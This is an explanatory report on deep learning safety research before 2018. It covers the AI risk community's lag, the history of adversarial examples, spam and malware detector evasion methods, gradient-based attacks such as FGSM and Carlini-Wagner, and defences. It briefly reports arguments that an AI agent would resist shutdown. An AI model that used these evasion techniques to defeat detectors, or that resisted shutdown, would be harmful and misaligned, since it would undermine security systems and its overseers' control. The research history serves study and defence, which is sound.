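# Safety-relevant deep learning research outside the AI risk community before 2018

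## What is the delay in question, and whose work counts as outside?

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal settings. It became the leading AI method after 2012, and over the next five years machine learning researchers found a series of weaknesses in the systems it produces. Tiny changes to an input can fool these systems, and it is hard to see why they give the answers they give. They are often confident about inputs unlike anything in their training, and they pick up social bias from their data. Most of the researchers who found these weaknesses had no special interest in the idea that AI might one day cause a catastrophe. A much smaller group did, and critics have faulted that group for coming late to deep learning. Whether that criticism is fair depends partly on whose work one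 counts.

### Deep networks and the 2012 date

A deep network is a model made of many layers of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a connection strength, or weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the $x$ values are the inputs, the $w$ values are the weights, $b$ is an adjustable offset and $f$ is the curve. *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (Wang and Raj, 2017), a history of the field, explains that a single unit of this type can only draw a straight boundary between inputs. It can compute "A or B" but not "exactly one of A and B". Adding layers removes this limit because later units work on the outputs of earlier ones.

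Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training usually starts from random weights and measures how wrong the network is on many examples with known answers. That measure is the loss, $L$. Cold Takes' *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* has a plain account of the general idea, local search: take a candidate model, try small tweaks, keep one that does better, and repeat. Gradient descent is an efficient form of it. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight at once, so there is no need to try tweaks blindly, and each step moves all the weights a little way downhill:

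$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

Here $\nabla L(w)$ is the list of slopes and $\eta$ is the step size. Engineers repeat this step many times and end up with a network that works, without ever writing down the rule it follows.

They also end up with a network whose limits are hard to guess. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a network trained on black-and-white pictures of cats and dogs. It will probably cope with colour pictures of them, but it will not recognise a fish, since it has never had an example of one. People cannot always tell beforehand which new inputs a network will handle, like the colour pictures, and which it won't, like the fish.

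The usual starting date for modern deep learning is the autumn of 2012, when a team at the University of Toronto won the annual ImageNet contest in labelling photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network, now called AlexNet. It had 60 million parameters and 500,000 units, and the team trained it on 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories. On the test images from the 2010 contest, the right label was missing from its five best guesses 18.9 per cent of the time, considerably better than any earlier system. In the 2012 contest, a variant had an error rate of 15.3 per cent on the same measure, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The size of the improvement persuaded other researchers, and within a few years most of computer vision had moved to deep networks.

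2012 is not the only possible starting point for the deep learning era. In their table of milestones, Wang and Raj write that Geoffrey Hinton's 2006 work on training a network one layer at a time "opened current deep learning era", and their only entry for 2012 is dropout, a training technique. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) does date the turn to 2012, citing the computing power behind leading systems, which had doubled about every two years for decades and then began to double every few months. In the text, the doubling time is 3.4 months from 2012, while in a borrowed chart it is 5.7 months from around 2010. The better argument for 2012 is that few people relied on deep networks for anything before AlexNet, so few had reason to study how they fail.

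### The AI risk community and the complaint

The people who feared catastrophe from advanced AI were a small group in 2012. Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, which was soon to be renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The group also included an online forum, LessWrong, and a circle of donors. Burden and colleagues describe the group's research as drawing on decision theory and Bayesian probability, and as treating a future AI as a rational agent that always picks the action with the highest expected value. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an agent with almost any goal would tend to protect itself and gather resources, since both help with most goals. Bostrom later developed the point under the name "instrumental convergence". Nate Soares and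 colleagues showed in 2015 how hard it is to give such an agent an off switch. An agent that places too little value on being off resists shutdown, while one that places too much value on it provokes its overseers into pressing the button. These arguments don't depend on neural networks and offer little insight into them.

The complaint arises because AlexNet won in 2012, while people usually date the community's own safety research on deep networks to 2016. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, writes in *What just happened?* that the field began a partial shift to empirical work around the time of OpenAI's founding in December 2015. He names "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a June 2016 paper, as an early step. Also in 2016, Jessica Taylor of MIRI gave a conference talk on a research agenda for AI systems that resemble present-day machine learning, which *Using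 Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* presents as a new project. Burden and colleagues put the turn a little earlier, contrasting "largely theoretical" work before 2014 with a growing body of experiments after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that year.

Ngo is not neutral, since he thinks the shift went badly and wants to hold people to account for it. But he isn't arguing about the date, and his account fits Taylor's talk, which is a record from the time. So the complaint is roughly right about the facts. The delay, from autumn 2012 to June 2016, was a little under four years.

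### Two lags

That figure combines two delays. The research lag is the time from a deep learning milestone to the first research by anyone on a given safety problem of deep networks. The uptake lag is the time from the first outside result on a problem to its use in the AI risk community's research plans.

Adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets them wrong, show how much the research lag and the uptake lag can differ. Researchers reported them in deep networks in December 2013, so the research lag was a little over a year. If "Concrete Problems" was the first of the community's plans to make use of the finding, the uptake lag was about two and a half years, and most of the four-year delay on this problem was a delay in noticing or using existing work.

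The two lags also depend on the answers to different questions. Dating the start of deep learning to 2006 instead of 2012 adds six years to the research lag but doesn't change the uptake lag. Whether a particular researcher was "outside" the AI risk community affects only the uptake lag, which may shrink to nothing if that researcher is counted as a member all along. The research lag stays the same because it counts work by anyone.

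### The rules for "outside" and "safety-relevant"

Outside work is research done before 2018 on the failures of learning systems, in which neither the researchers nor their funders were motivated by fear of AI catastrophe. An academic who has never thought about catastrophe is not doing outside work under a grant from a foundation that is worried about it.

The rule for whose work counts as outside ignores employers, because considering them would misclassify "Concrete Problems". Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, introduced the paper on Google's research blog as a collaboration among scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. A rule based on employers would class it as ordinary industry and university research, although people usually cite it as marking the community's turn towards deep learning.

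A researcher's motive is harder to observe than their employer, but there is some evidence that the two groups' motives differed. In *Transcript*, a podcast record from the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, Conn (2016) recalled watching all four White House symposia on AI that summer and seeing researchers repeatedly stand up to insist that the talks cover only short-term issues. Conn worked for an organisation on the other side of that argument, and people at a public event may not say everything they think. Her account still makes it unlikely that the typical machine learning researcher of 2016 was quietly working on catastrophic risk.

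In measuring the lags, this report counts work as safety-relevant if it studies a failure that would matter more in a more capable system. This excludes most research on plain accuracy. Confusing two breeds of terrier, for example, does little harm, and better training will probably make the error less common. Research on networks that are confidently wrong about unfamiliar situations does count, because that failure is much more dangerous in a network that runs a power station than in one that sorts photographs. The rule requires a guess about future systems, and a researcher in 2014 could not have known for certain which faults would fade with scale.

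Others define safety more broadly. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides the subject into robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying them), alignment (steering systems) and "systemic safety" (reducing hazards in deployment). Most outside work on adversarial examples and unfamiliar inputs fits under the first two headings without needing any argument about advanced AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) is broader still and proposes to treat every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. That may well be the right way to run a field, but it is less useful for measuring a delay. People worried about harms from automated systems long before 2012, so under such a broad definition there would hardly be a lag to explain.

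*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an essay for the effective altruism community, which supplied much of the money and staff for AI risk work, estimates that academics in neighbouring areas contribute at least as much to AI safety as that community does, to within an order of magnitude. The estimate rests on many rough guesses, and the essay expresses low confidence in the particular numbers. It also describes the level of work when the essay was written, after 2018, so it cannot settle how much academics contributed before 2018. If they did contribute that much, a classification that leaves out their work would badly distort the picture of how neglected the problems were.

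### Five borderline people

Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the AlexNet paper. By 2013 he was at Google and had co-written the paper that reported adversarial examples in deep networks, so he contributed to both the milestone and one of the first safety-relevant results about it. The 2013 paper counts as outside, because the rule depends on motive at the time, and neither his employer nor the paper's subject points to concern about catastrophe. He became prominent for his concern about very powerful AI only much later. His work after he co-founded OpenAI at the end of 2015 is harder to classify. Some of OpenAI's backers gave money because they feared what AI might do, so the funding test would count much of its work as inside, including work meant purely to make models better. That result is absurd, and the rule has no clean way to avoid it.

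Ian Goodfellow is an even harder case, because his research was about failures throughout. He was a doctoral student at the University of Montreal when he co-wrote the 2013 paper, and he continued the work at Google. He spent part of 2016 and 2017 at OpenAI before returning to Google. His work at Montreal and Google counts as outside, at least by default, because classing a person as inside takes some positive evidence of the motive. For his time at OpenAI, the funding points to inside, but there is no comparable evidence of his own motive. A strict reading would class him as inside and then outside again within about a year, although he was studying the same thing.

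Chris Olah's work is hard to classify because his motive is unclear. He co-wrote "Concrete Problems" and announced it on Google's blog in June 2016, when he worked there, so he plainly cared about AI safety. But in the post he expected AI to be "overwhelmingly useful", called most earlier discussion of the risks "very hypothetical and speculative", and asked for practical engineering. He may have toned down his worries for a company blog, or he may have meant just what he wrote. His earlier work at Google on what networks respond to counts as outside by default. His research on the inside of networks from mid-2016 on is borderline, and Burden and colleagues now list the later part of it among the main strands of research on existential safety.

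Jacob Steinhardt is a clearer case, and he again shows that an employer is a poor guide to who counts as outside. In 2016 he was a doctoral student at Stanford, which makes him look like a typical academic, but he also co-authored "Concrete Problems". In a later post, *More Is Different for AI*, he says that he cares about risks from future machine learning systems. He counts as inside from 2016 at the latest. The rule fails for his papers with colleagues who did not share the concern, because the same theorem would be inside work for one author and outside work for another.

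Dan Hendrycks is the hardest of the five to classify. In 2016, as a student in Chicago, he published a method for detecting when a network faces an unfamiliar input. This is an ordinary machine learning topic, so the work counts as outside by default. But Hendrycks and a co-author later explained that the 2021 paper on unsolved problems was for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". In the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, he said he would rather win researchers over with interesting problems than with the philosophy of alignment. These remarks are about 2021 and cannot prove anything about 2016, but they show that an author can deliberately leave their real motive out of a paper. When that happens, the default credits outsiders with work that belongs to the AI risk community, and no opposite error offsets this.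 The uptake lag for research on unfamiliar inputs depends on whether Hendrycks was part of that community in 2016, which his published work from that year cannot settle.

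## What did adversarial examples show about trained networks?

The first people to study how to deliberately mislead a trained classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, were trying to stop junk email. A spam filter is a classifier with opponents, because senders can rewrite blocked messages and try again. Researchers were working on this problem by 2004, eight years before AlexNet. Their models were far simpler than deep networks, but several of their results came as a surprise when they reappeared in deep networks.

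### Spam filters

Many spam filters of the early 2000s used naive Bayes, which gives every word a score equal to the logarithm of how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the scores of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. A single unit of a network computes the same weighted sum, with words as the inputs and scores as the weights. A spammer can leave the sales pitch unchanged and add words with negative scores until the total drops below the threshold.

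Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled this as a game between filter and spammer. Every change to a message costs the spammer something, so the spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap between the message's total and the threshold:

$$\min \sum_i W_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \Delta_i \ge \text{gap}(x)$$

Here $W_i$ is the cost of change $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is the amount it subtracts from the total. The team tested the attack on a collection of 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, allowing up to 20 added words. A filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The team then built a filter that anticipated the spammer's best move, and it missed only 93. But this result required each side to know the other's costs exactly, which would rarely be true outside an experiment.

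*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) considered an attacker with much less information, who doesn't know the filter's weights and can only send test messages to see which ones it blocks. The attacker takes a blocked message and changes it, one feature at a time, into a message that gets through. The feature whose change flips the verdict must carry some weight, and the message at that point lies close to the filter's boundary. From there the attacker changes each of the other features until the verdict flips again, which gives that feature's relative weight. If features can take any value, the lowest-cost attack changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek proved that the number of test messages needed grows only polynomially with the number of features. For yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, finding the sign of every weight is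 NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method. The attacker can still find a disguise that costs at most twice the minimum, provided every change costs the same.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek showed that the attacks also worked on two kinds of filter trained on about half a million real messages from Hotmail users. An attacker with no access to a filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 or fewer words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam. An attacker who could send test messages to the filter needed only 30. Adding random dictionary words backfired, because so much spam already contained them.

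By 2006 the subject had grown enough for Barreno, Nelson and colleagues to draw up a taxonomy of attacks and a list of defences in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper that grew out of a 2010 talk, Huang, Joseph and colleagues used that name for what they called an emerging field.

### Following the slope

All of these attacks were on linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. Many people in the field thought nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two of its researchers, quotes a 2013 paper by Šrndić and Laskov on detecting malicious PDF files. The most aggressive attack in that paper got only 0.025 per cent of the malicious files past a nonlinear detector, and Šrndić and Laskov guessed that the detector's internal transformation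 was too complicated to invert.

Biggio, Roli and their co-workers suspected that the attack was simply the wrong one, because it suited linear detectors. An attacker doesn't need to invert the transformation. The gradient of the detector's score with respect to the input gives the direction in which the score changes fastest, and the attacker can follow it downhill. If $g(x)$ is the score for "malicious", the attacker solves

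$$\min_{x'} \; g(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \le d_{\max}$$

where $d$ measures how far the altered input $x'$ is from the original $x$, and $d_{\max}$ is the most the attacker can change. In a 2013 paper they used this method to evade nonlinear detectors, neural networks among them, and to produce misclassified images of handwritten digits. They also trained a stand-in model on similar data, attacked that, and found that the altered inputs usually worked on the original target too. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same method to show that the nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

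### The 2013 result on deep networks

According to Biggio and Roli, who draw partly on a talk by Ian Goodfellow, the Google team that found the same weakness in deep networks that year wanted to see what features a network had learned and was not thinking about attackers. The team searched for the smallest change to a picture that would change its label. They expected the background or the object's shape to change, but the changes were almost invisible.

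Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, explain why this was odd. People had assumed that a network that labels new photographs well must at least behave sensibly very close to a photograph it gets right, since a tiny change to the pixels doesn't turn a car into something else. To test the assumption, the team set up a search. Let $x$ be an image with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, $f$ the network's labelling rule and $l$ any label other than the one the network gives. The task is to find the smallest change $r$ that produces $l$:

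$$\min_r \; \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The term $\lVert r \rVert_2$ is the ordinary length of $r$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The last condition ensures that the result is a valid image.

Solving this exactly is hard, because the label jumps from one value to another and so has no useful slope. The team therefore replaced the requirement on the label with a penalty:

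$$\min_r \; c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

The loss is small when the network gives label $l$ with high confidence, and it varies smoothly with the pixels. An optimiser can therefore follow its slope as in training, but change the image while the weights stay fixed. The team used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent slopes, in a version that keeps pixel values within their limits. The constant $c$ sets how heavily the size of the change is penalised, and the team searched for a value at which the change was just enough to make the network give label $l$. Because the loss has many local minima, the method finds a small change but not necessarily the smallest.

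The method succeeded on every image tested, in every network studied. In one of these networks, AlexNet, the average distortion for 64 randomly chosen images was 0.006508. If that figure is the root-mean-square change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, as in the paper's experiments on digits, it is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. AlexNet labelled the original images shown in the paper correctly, but it labelled all of their altered versions "ostrich".

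Random noise does far less damage than targeted distortion. On MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units got every training image wrong after targeted distortions with an average size of 0.058. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused a 5 per cent error rate. Ordinary testing would therefore almost never reveal the problem, even if the test included noisy images.

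### How far the examples transfer

Szegedy and colleagues were most surprised that examples made to mislead one network also misled others, even networks trained on different images. To test this, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B on one half, but gave B hidden layers of different sizes. Network C had the same shape as A and was trained on the other half. They then distorted the test images to mislead A and tested all three networks on them.

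| Test images | Error of A | Error of B (same data as A) | Error of C (different data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made to mislead A, size 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Made to mislead A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |

At the smallest distortion that misleads A, the examples barely transfer to C, which gets 5.9 per cent of them wrong, against 2.4 per cent for images with noise. Transfer becomes strong only when the distortion grows by more than half in the same direction. Transfer between network designs is just as uneven. Examples made for a network with two layers of 100 units raised the error of a network with two layers of 200 to 6.6 per cent, while examples made for the larger network gave the smaller one an error of 20.3 per cent. Some of the high error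 rates for linear classifiers are not evidence of transfer. A heavily restricted linear model got 21.1 per cent of the examples made for the smaller network wrong, but it also got 21.2 per cent of the unaltered training images wrong.

So the claim that a "relatively large fraction" of examples transfer is somewhat overstated for the smallest changes, though it holds for slightly larger ones. This fits Biggio and Roli's argument that a minimal change is a good way to measure how sensitive a model is, but a poor picture of an attack. A real attacker will go as far past the decision boundary as the limit on changes allows, which also makes the attack more likely to work on another model.

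Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in tiny, very improbable pockets scattered everywhere, as the rational numbers lie among the reals, so that there is one near almost every image but a test set hardly ever contains one. They also calculated upper limits on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input, which ranged from 2.75 to 11. Multiplying the eight limits together gives about 790,000, leaving aside the normalisation steps between layers. This allows a tiny change to have a huge effect but, as they acknowledge, does not prove that one does, because the change that one layer magnifies most need not produce the change that the next layer magnifies most. A small limit would have ruled adversarial examples out.

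### Was it a rediscovery?

Biggio and Roli complain that a growing number of papers date adversarial machine learning to 2014, when the work of Szegedy and colleagues came out at a conference. They trace it to 2004 and point to a 2007 workshop at the main neural network conference and a yearly workshop on AI and security that was in its tenth edition by 2017. They also say that the wrong date led deep learning researchers to rediscover what the older field already knew. For example, distillation, a defence that makes a network's gradient hard to use, failed against attacks built on a stand-in model, a kind of attack that the 2013 paper by Biggio's group had already described.

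Biggio and Roli are defending their own priority, since some of the earlier work they cite is theirs, but the dates are a matter of record. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, a survey by computer scientists at two Dutch universities, also date the field to Dalvi's team and say that recent work on deep networks seems unaware of what came before. Still, calling the 2013 result a rediscovery understates it. The earlier research was on security systems, such as spam filters and virus detectors, where everyone expected an opponent. Szegedy and colleagues found the weakness in the best image classifiers of the day, on a task with no opponent. People could not see their changes to the images, whereas a reader would notice 20 words added to a spam message, even if the sales pitch stayed intact.

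This has little effect on the research lag. Neither Dalvi's nor Lowd and Meek's models were deep, so December 2013 remains a reasonable date. The 2013 attack by Biggio's group did cover neural networks, but using that paper's date would change the lag by less than a year. The answer was not clearly available in 2012, because specialists still disagreed about whether nonlinear models were safe. The episode also shows that two branches of academic machine learning could miss each other's work for years, even without a disagreement about AI catastrophe to divide them.

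### The linear explanation

A year after the first paper, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) rejected the idea that adversarial examples lie in pockets. It argued that they arise because networks are too linear, whereas most people had blamed extreme nonlinearity.

Their argument starts from a single weighted sum. Add a change $\eta$ to the input $x$, and the sum becomes

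$$w^\top (x + \eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

Suppose no input may change by more than $\epsilon$. The attacker gets the largest increase by raising every input with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowering every input with a negative weight by $\epsilon$, so that $\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(w)$. Each of the $n$ inputs then adds $\epsilon$ times the size of its weight. If the average size of a weight is $m$, the total shift is

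$$w^\top \eta = \epsilon \, m \, n$$

The limit on each pixel stays the same however many pixels there are, but the shift grows in proportion to their number.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has $n = 150{,}528$ inputs. Suppose the average weight has size $m = 0.01$ and $\epsilon$ is 0.007, which Goodfellow and colleagues used on photographs because it matched the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The attack then shifts the weighted sum by $0.007 \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528$, or about 10.5. If a yes-or-no classifier converts that sum into a probability with the logistic function, the shift can lower the probability of "yes" from 99 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If each input moves up or down by 0.007 at random and the weights are all of similar size, the typical shift is $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$,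 or about 0.03, nearly 400 times smaller. This accounts for the difference between noise and attack in the 2013 experiments.

A deep network is not one weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that engineers deliberately build networks to behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Over a short distance, then, the network's loss should behave like a weighted sum of the pixels, whose weights are the slopes of the loss. This gives a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method:

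$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's parameters, $y$ the correct label and $\nabla_x$ the slope with respect to each pixel. Training already computes slopes like these for the weights, so one extra pass through the network replaces the L-BFGS search.

The method worked on every type of model that Goodfellow and colleagues report testing, but much better on some than on others. On MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$, a maxout network (whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums) got 89.4 per cent of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. A linear classifier with no hidden layers got 99.9 per cent wrong, at 79.3 per cent confidence. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, a network got 87.15 per cent wrong at 96.6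 per cent confidence. A change of 0.25 on MNIST is easy to see, so the result is not evidence about invisible changes. Goodfellow and colleagues reasonably defend the size of the change by noting that the digits are nearly pure black and white and people still read them easily.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested two other explanations. One was that each network has its own quirks, in which case averaging several networks should cancel them out. A group of twelve networks still misclassified 91.1 per cent of the adversarial examples. The other was that networks learn only to separate categories, not what real digits look like, in which case a model trained to capture the digits themselves should resist adversarial examples. The model tested had an error rate of 97.5 per cent, although the paper notes that another model of that type might do better.

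The linear view also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between models. When Goodfellow and colleagues varied $\epsilon$ along the attack direction, the scores for each digit changed almost linearly and the network stayed wrong over a wide range of values, which doesn't fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. On the linear view, any change that points broadly in the right direction will work, and networks trained on the same task share these directions because they end up with similar weights. The team tested this by giving examples made for a maxout network to a linear classifier and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored centre. When the maxout network and the linear classifier both made a mistake, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure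 was 54.3 per cent. This supports the idea that a shared linear component explains much of the transfer, but the RBF network's matches leave a good deal unexplained, as the team acknowledges.

The RBF network still got 55.4 per cent of the adversarial digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2 per cent, against 60.6 per cent on clean digits. However, such networks generalise poorly, and the team could not get deeper versions to train well. They concluded that models that are easy to train are also easy to mislead.

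### The dispute over the cause

The success of the fast method shows that networks are roughly linear over the distances it covers, but not that this linearity causes their weakness to adversarial examples. Serban and colleagues found in 2020 that researchers had still not agreed on whether it does.

Tanay and Griffin made the most direct objection, which Serban and colleagues summarise. Doubling the number of pixels in an image doubles the shift an attacker can cause, but they argued that it also doubles the sum the image itself produces, so the attack is no stronger relative to that sum. In the worked example above, a shift of 10.5 is decisive if the ordinary sum is around 5 and trivial if it is around 1,000. Tanay and Griffin also showed how to build linear models that resist adversarial examples. Such models are counterexamples to the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that linear behaviour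 in many dimensions is enough to cause the problem. Linearity may still contribute, which is roughly what Serban and colleagues conclude.

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary between categories is tilted. Real images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. Training makes the boundary separate the categories along the sheet but does little to control the angle at which the boundary crosses it. If the boundary lies nearly flat against the sheet, a short step off the sheet crosses the boundary. They expected these steps to lie along directions in which real images hardly vary, and considered the weakness a kind of overfitting. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by removing the features that vary least, and robustness barely improved. Removing features with low mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one quantity from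 another, had a large effect. These results are evidence against the prediction about variation, although the boundary could still tilt for some other reason.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a single fixed change can mislead a network on many different images. This is hard to explain if adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets, but it fits the idea of shared directions. They suggested that the boundaries around different images have a common geometry, which one change can exploit. Gu and Rigazio had already measured the supposed pockets and found them fairly large and continuous, so the original guess seems mostly wrong.

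Gilmer and colleagues attributed adversarial examples mainly to the geometry of high-dimensional space, with little role for the network itself. On an artificial dataset whose geometry they knew exactly, they found that whenever a classifier made even a few errors on test data, most of the points it got right lay close to one it got wrong. In a space with very many dimensions, even a small region of errors is close to almost every point. If this carries over to photographs, only a classifier that makes no errors would be free of adversarial examples, and no one has built such a classifier. Serban and colleagues caution that the evidence does not yet extend to large models on real data.

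*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues, argues that images contain patterns that predict the label but are too faint or strange for people to notice. A network trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that helps, including these "non-robust features", and an adversarial change works by altering them. In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered training images so that a network gave each one a wrong label, then relabelled the images to match the mistakes. The new training set looked mislabelled to a person, but a fresh network trained on it still did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. The alterations must therefore have carried real information about the categories. This also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since different networks trained on similar data will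 find the same patterns. The experiment shows that some adversarial changes work this way, but it can't show that all of them do, and a network could have both non-robust features and a badly placed boundary.

### Do networks learn human concepts?

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from their results that classifiers that do very well on test data are "not learning the true underlying concepts". They compared what these classifiers had built to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up only for inputs that resemble real data.

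What adversarial examples show about a network's concepts depends on their cause. If Gilmer and colleagues are right, they show little, because even a classifier with a nearly correct concept of a cat would misclassify some images close to most cat images. Under the linear explanation, a network may have learned something sensible about the region where real images lie but extend it too confidently beyond that region. The RBF network's low confidence on its mistakes suggests that this overconfidence comes partly from how engineers design networks, and not from what the data can teach.

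Unlike the Potemkin village comparison, the 2019 account implies that the network has learned real patterns that work on new images. But its category "ostrich" may depend on patterns that no person would use or could see. A test set of ordinary photographs cannot distinguish such a category from the human one, because the two categories match on nearly every photograph in it. This limitation is the best reason to count the work as safety-relevant in the sense used here, since people would rely on the same sort of test to check a far more capable system.

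If the 2019 account is correct, training for higher accuracy will not close the gap and may widen it, because the strange patterns help the network classify ordinary images correctly. Serban and colleagues cite supporting work by Tsipras and colleagues, who found that making a classifier robust reduced its accuracy, whatever the type of model.

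## Could the weakness be fixed?

The simplest remedy, now called adversarial training, is to add adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to a network's training images. Szegedy and colleagues tried this in 2013, but they needed a slow L-BFGS search to find each example. The fast gradient sign method made generating examples fast enough to produce them in bulk. Adversarial training was the first serious defence, and it has outlasted nearly all of the more sophisticated ones.

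### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the ordinary training loss with a mixture of two losses, one on the clean image and one on an adversarial version of it:

$$\tilde{J} = \alpha J(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, J\big(\theta,\; x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big)$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives the two losses equal weight. The slopes change whenever the weights do, so training generates new adversarial examples against the current network at every step. On MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$, this cut the maxout network's error on fast-gradient examples from 89.4 per cent to 17.9 per cent. It also cut an enlarged network's error on ordinary digits from 1.14 per cent to 0.78 per cent. Networks trained on images with random noise instead still got 86.2 or 90.4 per cent of the adversarial examples wrong, depending on the type of noise.

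The network was still very confident in its remaining mistakes, at 81.4 per cent on average. A bigger problem is that the team tested the network with the same one-step attack they had used in training, so the 17.9 per cent figure is weak evidence of how well it would cope with a stronger attack.

### Defensive distillation

In late 2015 Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence that used no adversarial examples at all. The last layer of a classifier gives each category a score, or logit, $Z_i$. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

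$$F_i = \frac{e^{Z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly. The defence begins by training a network at a high temperature and recording the probabilities it gives for each training image. A handwritten 7 might get 90 per cent for "7" and 8 per cent for "1". A second network with the same design then learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same high temperature, and is used with $T$ set back to 1. Researchers hoped that these softer labels would stop the second network from overfitting and so remove the blind spots.

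The defence looked very effective. On one network, it cut the success rate of an existing attack from 95 per cent to under 0.5 per cent. The team's explanation was that the slopes attackers follow had shrunk by a factor of about $10^{30}$.

The shrinking can be worked out for two categories, where the slope of the winning probability $p$ with respect to the gap $d$ between the logits is $p(1-p)$. When $d$ is large, this is roughly $e^{-d}$. A network trained at a high temperature learns large logits, and at $T=1$ a gap of 69 gives a slope of about $10^{-30}$. An attack that follows the slope then has almost no slope to use, but the boundary between the categories could be exactly where it was before.

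Defensive distillation hindered attacks by enlarging a network's logits, but an attacker could reverse this. In July 2016 Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, shrank the logits before computing the slopes and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4 per cent of MNIST images and altered 4.7 per cent of the pixels on average. In the same month, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also resisted the fast gradient sign method. Both results can be right, because distillation stopped attacks designed before it existed but failed against one designed to defeat it.

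A month later Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, published a more general set of attacks. To make an image $x$ receive a chosen label $t$, the version that measures ordinary distance solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

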